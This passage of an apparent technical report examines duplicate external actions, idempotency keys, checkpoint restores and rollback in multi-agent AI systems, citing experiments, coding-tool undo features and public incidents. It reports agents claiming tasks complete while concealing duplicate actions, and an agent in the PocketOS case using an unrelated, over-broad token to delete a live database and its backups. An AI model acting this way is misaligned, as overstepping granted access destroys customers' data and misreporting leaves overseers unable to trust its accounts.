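The same problem seems likely with parallel subagents. Like a delayed request, an email that a subagent is still writing doesn't appear in the Sent folder, so two subagents can both check the folder and then both send the email. Li tested agents one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

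In Li's original setup, only two of the eleven kinds of action that are unsafe to repeat accepted keys. Li then added keys to all of them and reran the tests with four models:

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Duplicates with few keys available | Duplicates with keys for every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 9% | 4% |
| It took effect, but the service reported an error | Server error | 21% | 6% |
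| It took effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch took effect | Timeout | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% | 7% |

The last row shows why an agent should send a key with its first attempt. The agent sees no error, so it has no reason to check or retry, but the service still acts twice.

Waiting before a retry helps if the service guarantees a short maximum delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited an hour completed 84% of tasks without a duplicate, compared with 92% for agents that had keys and didn't wait.

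When keys were available everywhere, agents mostly used them correctly. Li counted 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key, and none produced a duplicate. Of the 56 retries where the first attempt had no key, 68% produced a duplicate. Agents wrote a new key for a retry in only two cases, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates. Li suggests the harness should keep one key for each intended action and replace any different key the model supplies.

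The agents' own reports are a poor way to find duplicates. In 90% of trials with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. In 80%, it also listed no action as uncertain, so an orchestrator relying on its report would have no reason to investigate. Agents didn't seem more careful with irreversible actions. They repeated emails and comments without checking in 9.6% of trials with an unclear failure, and reversible actions in 6.3%, a difference that chance could explain.

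### Knowing whether the action happened

Even if the company can prevent a second email, it may not know whether the first one went out. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, built a program that records each action before sending it, attaches a key, and queries the target system after a crash to find out what happened. Xu interrupted the program at chosen moments and compared it with simpler versions. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, the full program repeated no actions, while each of three simpler versions repeated 117.

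Xu also removed one kind of protection at a time. Without the program's record of actions, keys at the target still prevented every duplicate. But in all 170 relevant trials, an action took effect without the program recording its completion. A rollback that relied on the program's record could miss that action. When Xu restored the record but stopped the program from checking the target system to see what had happened, all 100 crashes that came just after an action took effect remained unresolved.

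The full program handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the least protected version, which would matter less for agents that spend most of their time generating text. Xu's reuse of prerecorded model outputs is a more serious limit. It meant that every repeated request had the same content as the original, but a model that writes a request again may change its content.

*UndoBench* gives similar evidence about keys, but from live models. When the services removed duplicates in all 12 test workflows, agents produced no duplicates in 960 trials and recovered in 97% of the eligible ones. With the benchmark's standard version of idempotency keys, which not every service fully supported, they recovered in 33%. The remaining failures came from the models' errors in writing requests or planning later steps.

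### Duplicates after a return to a checkpoint

Some software repeats work after a pause by design. In LangGraph, a step can pause to wait for a person's approval. LangChain's documentation page *Interrupts* explains that the step restarts from the beginning when it resumes, so an email it sent before the pause goes out again. If the pause happens in a nested workflow, the parent step that started the workflow restarts too. An orchestrator that emails a customer and then delegates work in the same step could therefore send the email twice if a subagent pauses for approval.

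Repeats can also build up. Suppose a single step loops three times, each time sending an email and then waiting for an answer. It sends one email before the first pause. Each answer restarts the step from the top, so it sends two emails after the first answer, three after the second and three after the third, for a total of nine instead of three. LangChain warns against such loops and advises developers to put external actions after the pause or in a separate step. According to a discussion on its forum, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, code inside a step has no supported way to detect whether it is resuming.

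In these cases, ordinary code repeats the action and could calculate the same key each time. It is harder if the model itself chose the key after the checkpoint. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with a simulated bank that recognises duplicates by a reference number:

1. The agent reached a checkpoint, generated a random reference number and transferred $500 to a person called Bob.
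2. The agent crashed after the transfer, and the harness restored it to the checkpoint.
3. The agent generated a different reference number and made the transfer again. The bank treated this as a new transaction, so Bob received $1,000.

This happened in all 10 trials with a restoration and in none of the 10 without one. The agent was Claude Code running Qwen3-32B. With so few trials, the true rate after a restoration in this setup could plausibly be as low as about 70%, which is still a serious risk.

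Zheng and colleagues attribute the duplication to language models not writing the same request twice. That may not be the main cause here, because the reference number was random, and an ordinary program restored to a point before generating it could also produce a different one. In Li's experiment, agents almost never changed an existing key, perhaps because they could still see their first attempt, which a restored agent can't. A likely remedy is for the harness to choose the key and store it where a restoration won't erase it.

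#### Replaying a call or starting a new branch

Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy, ACRFence, that doesn't require the service to accept keys. It stores a log of irreversible calls outside the agent. After a restoration, a small language model compares each new call with the log. If the new call has the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded answer without acting again. If the purpose differs, for example because the money would go to someone else, ACRFence blocks the call until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the run.

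Zheng and colleagues haven't built or evaluated ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the model making the comparison could make mistakes. If it treated a duplicate payment as new, the payment would be repeated only if somebody then approved a new branch. Treating a new payment as a duplicate is probably harder to notice, because the agent would receive an old answer and believe it had made the new payment. Li mentions another system, AgentRewind, which also replays external calls from a log after a rewind.

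If the agent crashes before an answer arrives, a log of answers has no record of that action. This is a form of the output commit problem, and Xu's program handles it by recording the action before sending it. If the agent repeats an unfinished action, the program reports it as uncertain instead of sending it again. ACRFence's comparison also runs only after a restoration, so it wouldn't stop three subagents from emailing the same customer during normal work.

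Zheng and colleagues also found that restoring an agent can bring back a one-time approval it has already used, so a service should keep its own record of used approvals.

### Reports from twelve frameworks

Zheng and colleagues collected at least 45 reports of problems with tool calls from 12 agent frameworks and concluded that none guarantees that an external action happens exactly once. At least eight of the reports are about LangGraph. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed that steps run again when execution resumes and said this would be difficult to change.

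Some of the underlying reports describe different problems. In *Stopping duplicate Stripe charges in n8n (webhook retries)*, a user of the workflow tool n8n explains that customers paid twice because Stripe sent the same webhook, an automatic notification of an event, more than once. Each notification restarted the workflow, without a model writing a new request or anyone restoring a checkpoint. Other users pointed out that the notification's identifier could serve as the key.

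Repeated notifications could also affect the agent program OpenClaw, which could accept and process the same message from a chat service more than once, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-r9q5-c7qc-p26w* (2026). For LiveKit, a framework for voice agents, Zheng and colleagues cite a report of duplicate requests to a language model and the resulting cost. For the code editor Cursor, they cite a complaint that undoing one agent's work affects other agents.

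The collection is good evidence that duplicates arise in many products and for several reasons. It can't show how often they happen, because nobody knows how many runs each framework's users completed without trouble. A popular framework will attract more reports even if it is safer, and several reports may describe one bug. Many duplicates probably go unreported, because the agents in Li's trials rarely mentioned theirs. A framework's developers could estimate the rate better by counting, for a sample of tasks, how many external actions each task required and how many took place.

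### Cleaning up duplicates

Someone has to confirm that an action is a duplicate before undoing it. Bob's two transfers have different reference numbers, and each looks legitimate in the bank's records. The company might have owed Bob two payments of $500.

The content of two identical payment requests isn't enough to tell whether the second was intended. tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026) distinguishes an agent that repeats a call because of an error from one that got a valid answer and deliberately tries again. If the idempotency key depends only on the content, the service would wrongly treat two intended, identical calls as one. Better evidence would be how many payments the task called for, whether both came from the same step, and whether a timeout or restoration occurred between them. If the harness never logged which step each payment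 belonged to, a person may have to ask whoever requested the work.

Li's method of grading trials is also useful for clean-up. For each action, let $n$ be the number of times the task required it, $x$ the number of times it took effect, and $\ell$ the number of those effects that remain. The action was duplicated if $x > n$. Clean-up aims to reduce $\ell$ to $n$, but it can't change $x$. If a customer owed one payment and made two, refunding one gives $n = 1$, $x = 2$ and $\ell = 1$. Li still counts this as a duplicate because the customer paid twice. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) likewise warns that a final state can look correct while hiding an extra irreversible action. If a company sends two identical emails, it can't reduce $\ell$ below 2.

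#### Two agents that both issue the refund

Cleaning up duplicates can create new ones. Suppose a customer has paid twice, and the billing subagent and the support subagent both notice. If they both refund the same charge, the service may reject the second refund, as Li's simulated billing service does. But if they refund different charges, both refunds are valid, and the customer has paid nothing. If each subagent picked one of the two charges at random, this would happen half the time.

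Two rules together would prevent the extra refund. Every agent should keep the earliest charge and refund the later one, and should derive the refund's key from the charge's identifier, not from the agent issuing the refund. Both subagents would then send the same request with the same key. The orchestrator could also give all clean-up to one subagent, but without a stable key, that subagent might still repeat a refund after a crash.

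Other compensating actions have less protection against duplication. If three subagents each apologise for the extra emails, the customer gets three more. An email service that accepts idempotency keys could prevent this only if all three apologies used the same key. If a company asks Bob twice to return $500, it may get $1,000 back, and a bank has no reason to reject an ordinary transfer.

An agent can also clean up too early. If it checks the account before a second charge appears, it finds only one charge and concludes that nothing is wrong. A later check would catch the second charge, but unless the maximum delay is known, the agent can't tell when it is safe to stop checking.

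#### Doing an action again on purpose

Reusing an idempotency key can prevent an agent from redoing an action that was undone. Suppose the company refunds a charge and then decides that the charge was correct. If an agent charges the customer again with the same key within 24 hours, Stripe returns the stored result of the first charge instead of making a new one. The agent may conclude that the customer has paid, even though the money was refunded.

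The harness therefore has to keep the old key for a retry but use a new one when somebody deliberately repeats the action. It could include in the key a number that increases only when a person or the orchestrator orders a repeat. ACRFence makes the same distinction between replaying a call and starting a new branch. The 24-hour limit also causes the opposite problem, since a run that pauses for two days and then retries a charge with the correct key may charge the customer twice.

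## What deployed products and reported incidents show about undo

Suppose the company in the Legacy example decides, an hour after the run, to put everything back. The operator, meaning the person who has to do this, needs five things:

1. A complete record of what every agent did, including the commands that subagents ran.
2. One identifier for the run in every system it touched. Without it, the operator can't tell customers whom the database subagent moved to Standard from customers who switched by themselves in the same hour.
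3. The earlier values of everything the run changed, stored where the agents couldn't delete them.
4. Credentials that still work. If the database subagent's access expired with its task, somebody else needs permission to restore the records.
5. Time before other people or programs act on the changes.

A missing item can make the others useless. For example, a full set of old values doesn't help much if the emails have already gone out. Current products provide some of these items, mostly for files on one computer.

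### Rewind functions in coding tools

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a checkpoint before each of the user's prompts. The user can later return the files, the conversation or both to that point. As of 22 September 2026, Anthropic listed these gaps in its documentation:

- Rewinding doesn't restore files that a shell command changed.
- It doesn't restore most subagents' edits. The exception is a skill (a reusable set of instructions) that runs as a subagent in the foreground, which isn't the default.
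- It normally ignores edits by the user or by other sessions, unless they touch a file that the current session also edited.
- It skips files that the project reaches through links.

Claude Code keeps file snapshots for a session's 100 most recent checkpoints. By default, it deletes them about 30 days after the session's last snapshot.

The Claude Agent SDK, a kit for developers who build their own agents, has a similar function that the developer must switch on. As of 20 November 2026, Anthropic stated that this function doesn't track subagents' edits. If a shell command changed a file, the function restores it only if the main conversation had also edited that file with a file tool. Restoring files leaves the conversation unchanged, so the agent may keep working as if its edits were still there.

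These gaps matter most when an orchestrator delegates all the editing. Claude Code offers to restore files only if it captured some edits after the chosen prompt. If subagents made every edit, the user would probably see only the option to restore the conversation. Choosing it would remove the delegation from the main agent's conversation history but leave the subagents' changes in the project.

A partial restore could be worse, because it could leave the program in a state that no agent ever produced. Suppose the main agent edits a shared file, and a subagent then renames a function in that file and updates three other files that call it. Rewinding would restore the shared file's old text, including the function's old name, but the three other files would still call the function by its new name.

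Anthropic advises using Git to revert subagents' edits. That works well if the user committed everything before the run and each subagent had its own worktree. If all the subagents edited one folder, Git can show what changed since the last commit, but not which agent changed it.

OpenAI's command-line agent Codex had no finished undo function in April 2026, according to *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* (2026), a user's blog post about version 0.125. OpenAI had removed an experimental undo command after it caused more problems than it solved. A feature request for rolling back the conversation and files together was still open, with 92 user votes.

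Other companies save checkpoints at different moments. As of May 2026, GitHub described its Copilot CLI as tracking the file changes that Copilot makes. On another page, as of June 2026, GitHub described a snapshot of the whole workspace at each prompt. Tabnine, Salesforce and Replit document further variations, without dates:

| Tool | When it saves a checkpoint | What restoring does |
|---|---|---|
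| Claude Code | Before each prompt | Restores tracked files, the conversation or both |
| Copilot CLI | At each prompt | Returns the conversation, with or without the files |
| Tabnine CLI | At each call to a file-editing tool, but not for shell commands or when the user has switched off approvals | Reverts all files, with no way to select some |
| Salesforce's Agentforce | After every tool call, including shell commands | Returns to any of these points |
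| Replit | At checkpoints in the project's history | Removes all later changes, and reverts the database only if the user chooses this |

A snapshot of a whole folder captures every change in it, whether the change came from a file tool, a shell command or a subagent. But restoring the snapshot also removes everyone else's later work. A tool that tracks only its own edits leaves that work alone but misses some of what its own agents did.

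Neither design lets the operator undo one subagent's work and keep the rest. Agentforce's checkpoint after every tool call comes closest, but if several agents' calls alternated in one folder, restoring the checkpoint before a bad call would also undo every good call after it. Replit is unusual because it can restore a database as well as code. A user who restores only the code could end up with old code and new data, the mismatch that would leave Legacy customers without pricing rules.

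### Reports from Cursor users

The code editor Cursor also saves checkpoints, which its July 2025 documentation described as local snapshots of the agent's changes that don't include the user's own edits. Users have since reported two opposite faults.

A Cursor user with several agents open reported in the thread *In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent* that undoing one agent's changes also undid those of all the other active agents back to the same point. The user was running version 2.0.34, built on 29 October 2025. A staff member called it a critical regression and suggested trying version 2.0.40. The thread closed automatically without anyone confirming that the newer version fixed the problem.

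In *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, a user of a version 2.7 pre-release, built on 29 March 2026, found that returning to a checkpoint reverted the main agent's edits but not the subagents'. Staff called this a known issue, recommended a Git reset and promised to post any updates. This thread also closed without an update, so neither fault has a publicly confirmed fix in these threads.

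Undoing too little may be more dangerous than undoing too much, because a user who loses another agent's work will probably notice soon, while one who believes the project is back to normal may build on the subagents' leftover changes. The recommended hard reset is also imprecise. It discards all uncommitted changes to files Git tracks, including the user's own, and leaves newly created files behind, as it did in Cordon's tests.

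Two smaller reports concern agents working side by side. *Multiple Agents interfering*, about version 2.0, says that several agents can edit the same file, but the review may get stuck if the user accepts and discards their changes out of order. Prakash and Knister's program refuses a similar operation, undoing a selected edit, when a later edit conflicts with it. In *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, staff explain that cloud and background agents have no restore button by design, because their changes happen on another machine.

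Parallel agents could also destroy each other's uncommitted work. Agents that share a folder share its uncommitted changes, so an agent that runs a Git command to get a clean version for testing can remove another's half-finished edits. Git's stash command saves those edits first, but a hard reset doesn't.

In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, Razumovskiy describes losing all uncommitted changes during an agent session. Cursor staff suspected a bug in one of the product's internal operations rather than another agent, and expected the changes to be recoverable from the stash. The clearest evidence that agents overwrite each other's files still comes from experiments, such as Li and colleagues' Codex run and Liu and colleagues' tests of agents told to keep apart. Giving each agent a separate worktree prevents this overwriting.

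### Rollback handlers in workflow services

Some companies run their agents on a workflow service, which divides a program into steps and records each step's result so that the program can continue after a crash. Cloudflare added an undo feature to its service, as Kavitha, Malden and Venceslau explain in *How we built saga rollbacks for Cloudflare Workflows*. A developer can give each step a rollback handler, a function that compensates for it.

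In Cloudflare's example, a workflow takes money from an account at bank A, pays it into an account at bank B and emails both owners. If the payment into bank B fails permanently, Cloudflare runs the rollback handlers in the reverse order of when their steps started, and the money goes back to bank A. The handlers have the same retries and time limits as ordinary steps. After a crash, Cloudflare rebuilds any missing handlers by running the program again, using the recorded results instead of repeating finished steps.

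The handler for a failed step also runs, because the step may have taken effect before it failed. But the sample handler for bank B is unsafe in that case, because it does nothing if the step returned no result. Suppose bank B receives $500, but its reply gets lost and every retry fails too. Bank B's handler then does nothing, while bank A's returns $500 to the sender, so the money ends up in both accounts. A safer handler would use the payment's idempotency key to check whether bank B received the payment before deciding that there was nothing to reverse.

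Reversing the starting order can also go wrong when parallel steps change the same item. Suppose a plan costs $10, and each handler restores the price its step found:

1. Step A starts, but is slow.
2. Step B starts, finds $10 and sets the price to $12.
3. Step A finds $12 and sets the price to $15.
4. A later step fails. Cloudflare runs B's handler, which restores $10, and then A's handler, which restores $12.

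The price ends at $12, which came from a step that Cloudflare has supposedly reversed. Running A's handler first would have given $10. Kavitha and colleagues prefer starting order because it is predictable, whereas parallel steps may finish in any order. But the safe order depends on when the steps changed the price, which their start and finish times don't always show.

If one handler keeps failing, Cloudflare stops without running the rest. A caterer that refused a refund for the workshop could therefore prevent the rooms from being cancelled. Kavitha and colleagues also show an example of the code developers previously had to write by hand, which alerts a person to the failure and continues with the other reversals. Stopping is safer if a later reversal depends on the failed one, but bookings with different companies usually don't depend on each other.

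Handlers run only when the workflow itself fails. In the Legacy example, every step succeeded, so no handler would have run, and the operator would have needed some other way to start the reversal an hour later. The table compares Cloudflare's handlers and Claude Code's rewind function with the operator's requirements:

| What the operator needs | Claude Code's rewind | Cloudflare's handlers |
|---|---|---|
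| Complete record | Misses shell commands and most subagents' edits | Has every step, but not the separate calls an agent makes within a step |
| One identifier | Only within a session | The developer has to send one to each service |
| Earlier values | Saved for tracked files | Available only if the step saved or returned them |
| Working credentials | Needs only access to local files | The handler needs them when the workflow fails |
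| Time | About 30 days by default, if nobody has built on the files | Starts on failure, so it doesn't help with mistakes found after success |

### How common rollback is

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classifies 435 works about agents that keep information from one task to the next. It finds much more work on storing and retrieving this information than on correcting or removing it, and describes rollback as the rarest capability in the cycle of handling it. The standard for rollback is demanding because a system must also be able to roll back information and decisions derived from the bad item. The paper describes its collection as a map of a chosen field, not a complete census, and the collection includes benchmarks and memory studies that had no reason to offer rollback. The result is therefore evidence of what researchers have neglected, but it doesn't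 show what share of commercial products can undo a run.

Another problem with returning to saved state is that other parts of the system may have changed since the save. *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION* (Mozafari, 2026) examined the 100 most-starred public GitHub projects with working LangGraph code. Of these, 54 could save a workflow and resume it later. In 4 of the 54 (7.4%), the resumed workflow could combine its saved state with a prompt, model, search index or tool that had changed in the meantime. The audit found code that makes this mismatch possible but did not show that it had caused any failures, and a company may have protections outside the public code.

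In Mozafari's example, an agent collects evidence about suppliers and pauses for approval. During the pause, the company adopts a stricter policy and changes the meaning of a risk score. When the workflow resumes, one branch uses the saved findings while another follows the new rules. The final report combines both, even though no call has failed.

The same mixture could appear after an undo. If the operator restores a run to its state at nine o'clock and reruns part of it at noon, the agents get their old conversations back but may get new instructions and tools. The operator's list of earlier values should therefore include the instruction and tool versions. Mozafari built a program, SemIso, that saves these versions with each checkpoint and passes them on to subagents. It prevented all four kinds of mixture in a test workflow, and its checks took microseconds. Recording every version at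 the start also worked, as long as the workflow didn't discover new tools during the run.

Neither count measures whether frameworks repeat external actions after a restore, although Zheng and colleagues' review of 12 frameworks suggests that they can.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's main database. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

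A single Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 found two mismatched credentials while working in a test environment. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment and sent one request, which removed the live database. Railway kept the volume's ordinary backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, all within nine seconds.

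The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. People were already arriving to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. The restored database also no longer matched the payment service, which had not been restored to the same earlier time. PocketOS's newer customers had no accounts in the database, but the payment service kept billing them.

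More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data, but it had done so by 27 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes the recovery as apparently complete, and *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) also reports that PocketOS got its data back.

Railway's own account is Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site even for customers who haven't set up backups themselves, and these probably made the recovery possible. The agent's request had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's control panel. The data seems to have survived because there was a copy that the agent's token couldn't reach. Using the same token for the undo wouldn't have been safe, since a credential that can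 restore everything in an account can usually delete everything too.

The recovery came too late for Saturday's bookings. PocketOS presumably also had to merge the recovered database with the records its customers had rebuilt by hand over the weekend.

Before the incident, a volume deleted through Railway's control panel could be restored for 48 hours, but there was no such period when a program sent the instruction directly. Whether an agent's deletion could easily be undone therefore depended on which route the agent took. Railway extended the 48-hour period to direct requests that week, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), and it now also delays the deletion of backups.

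This protects against deleting a volume but not against changing the data inside it. A few weeks later, docrocket-mad asked for the same kind of rescue in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after a command inside a running database deleted all of a business's tables. According to the reply pinned as the solution, Railway's safeguards for deleted volumes didn't apply because the volume was intact. The customer had copied the remaining database files and was trying to rebuild the data from the database's log. The Legacy subagent's change to customers' plans is the same kind of case, because a hosting company would see a healthy database.

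### Deleted files and a lost television season

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The article is based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer had asked for copies of the files so that the agent could make and test corrections without touching the originals. Ten such jobs went well. In the eleventh, the test copy contained 614 Windows folders that were really links to the live files. When the agent cleaned up the copy, it followed the links and deleted the live files they pointed to.

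The deletion also removed Git's stored copies and history. Git's index survived, so Git could still list the names of thousands of files but had none of their contents. A recent copy on another machine would have made recovery simple, and other users recommended regularly uploading the project to a remote repository. None of the published details involves a second agent.

Private copies therefore protect the original only if they are separate from it. Claude Code's rewind function wouldn't restore files that a shell command had deleted. Its agent kit once had a related weakness. Before version 2.1.216, rewinding wrote and deleted through links, so an undo could change files outside the project. Attempts at clean-up can cause losses too. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent mistook a user's home folder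 for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error.

The third case may not involve an AI agent. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from a production company's server. Gil (2026) notes in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* that the claim came from unnamed sources. Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated, found no AI involvement, and blamed human error and a failed backup.

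The raw footage survived, regardless of who deleted the season, so editors can cut it again. The broadcaster moved the premiere from November to 2027. The editors are repeating the work from its original inputs, much as an orchestrator might rerun a subagent's task. The new edit will probably differ from the old one, which is acceptable for a television show, but a restored customer database must match the lost version exactly.

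### Which incidents become public

The PocketOS and September cases each involved one agent as far as anyone has reported, and the television case may have involved none. They provide useful evidence about backups and credentials, but almost none about undoing work by parallel agents.

Losses caused by parallel agents may go unreported because they are hard to trace, so the reported incidents don't show that such losses are rare. When a single agent deletes a database in nine seconds, the incident is easy to explain and the cause is obvious. In a case like the deleted export in the Legacy example, each subagent's log looks normal, and the company may blame a bug or never notice the loss. Even a user who sees the loss happen may not be able to tell what caused it, as Razumovskiy's case illustrates.

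Differences in reporting could easily hide a large problem. Suppose the public hears about one in ten losses caused by a single agent, but only one in a thousand caused by parallel agents. Then 20 single-agent losses and 200 parallel ones would lead, on average, to two news stories about single agents and 0.2 about parallel ones, so most likely there would be no story about a parallel loss.

Ordinary human mistakes also get less attention. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume with the same kind of request. *Postgress volume lost*, by antjanlaban, does not mention an AI agent, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. PocketOS had received similarly discouraging signs but got its data back after a very public complaint. The two cases may have differed technically, but publicity might have influenced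 how hard Railway looked for a copy. If so, the recovery rate among famous incidents is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can expect.

The first version of a story also tends to last. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* blamed an agent, although the text included TV4's denial. Registers of AI incidents can inherit such problems because they draw on press reports. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss, although Railway later recovered the data. The press report in AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the incident to Friday 25 April, but 25 April 2026 was a Saturday.

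Public reports almost never include successful undos. A developer who rewinds a bad edit in ten seconds has no reason to report it, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about restoring a backup. Public reports therefore can't be used to estimate how often undo works, with one agent or with many.
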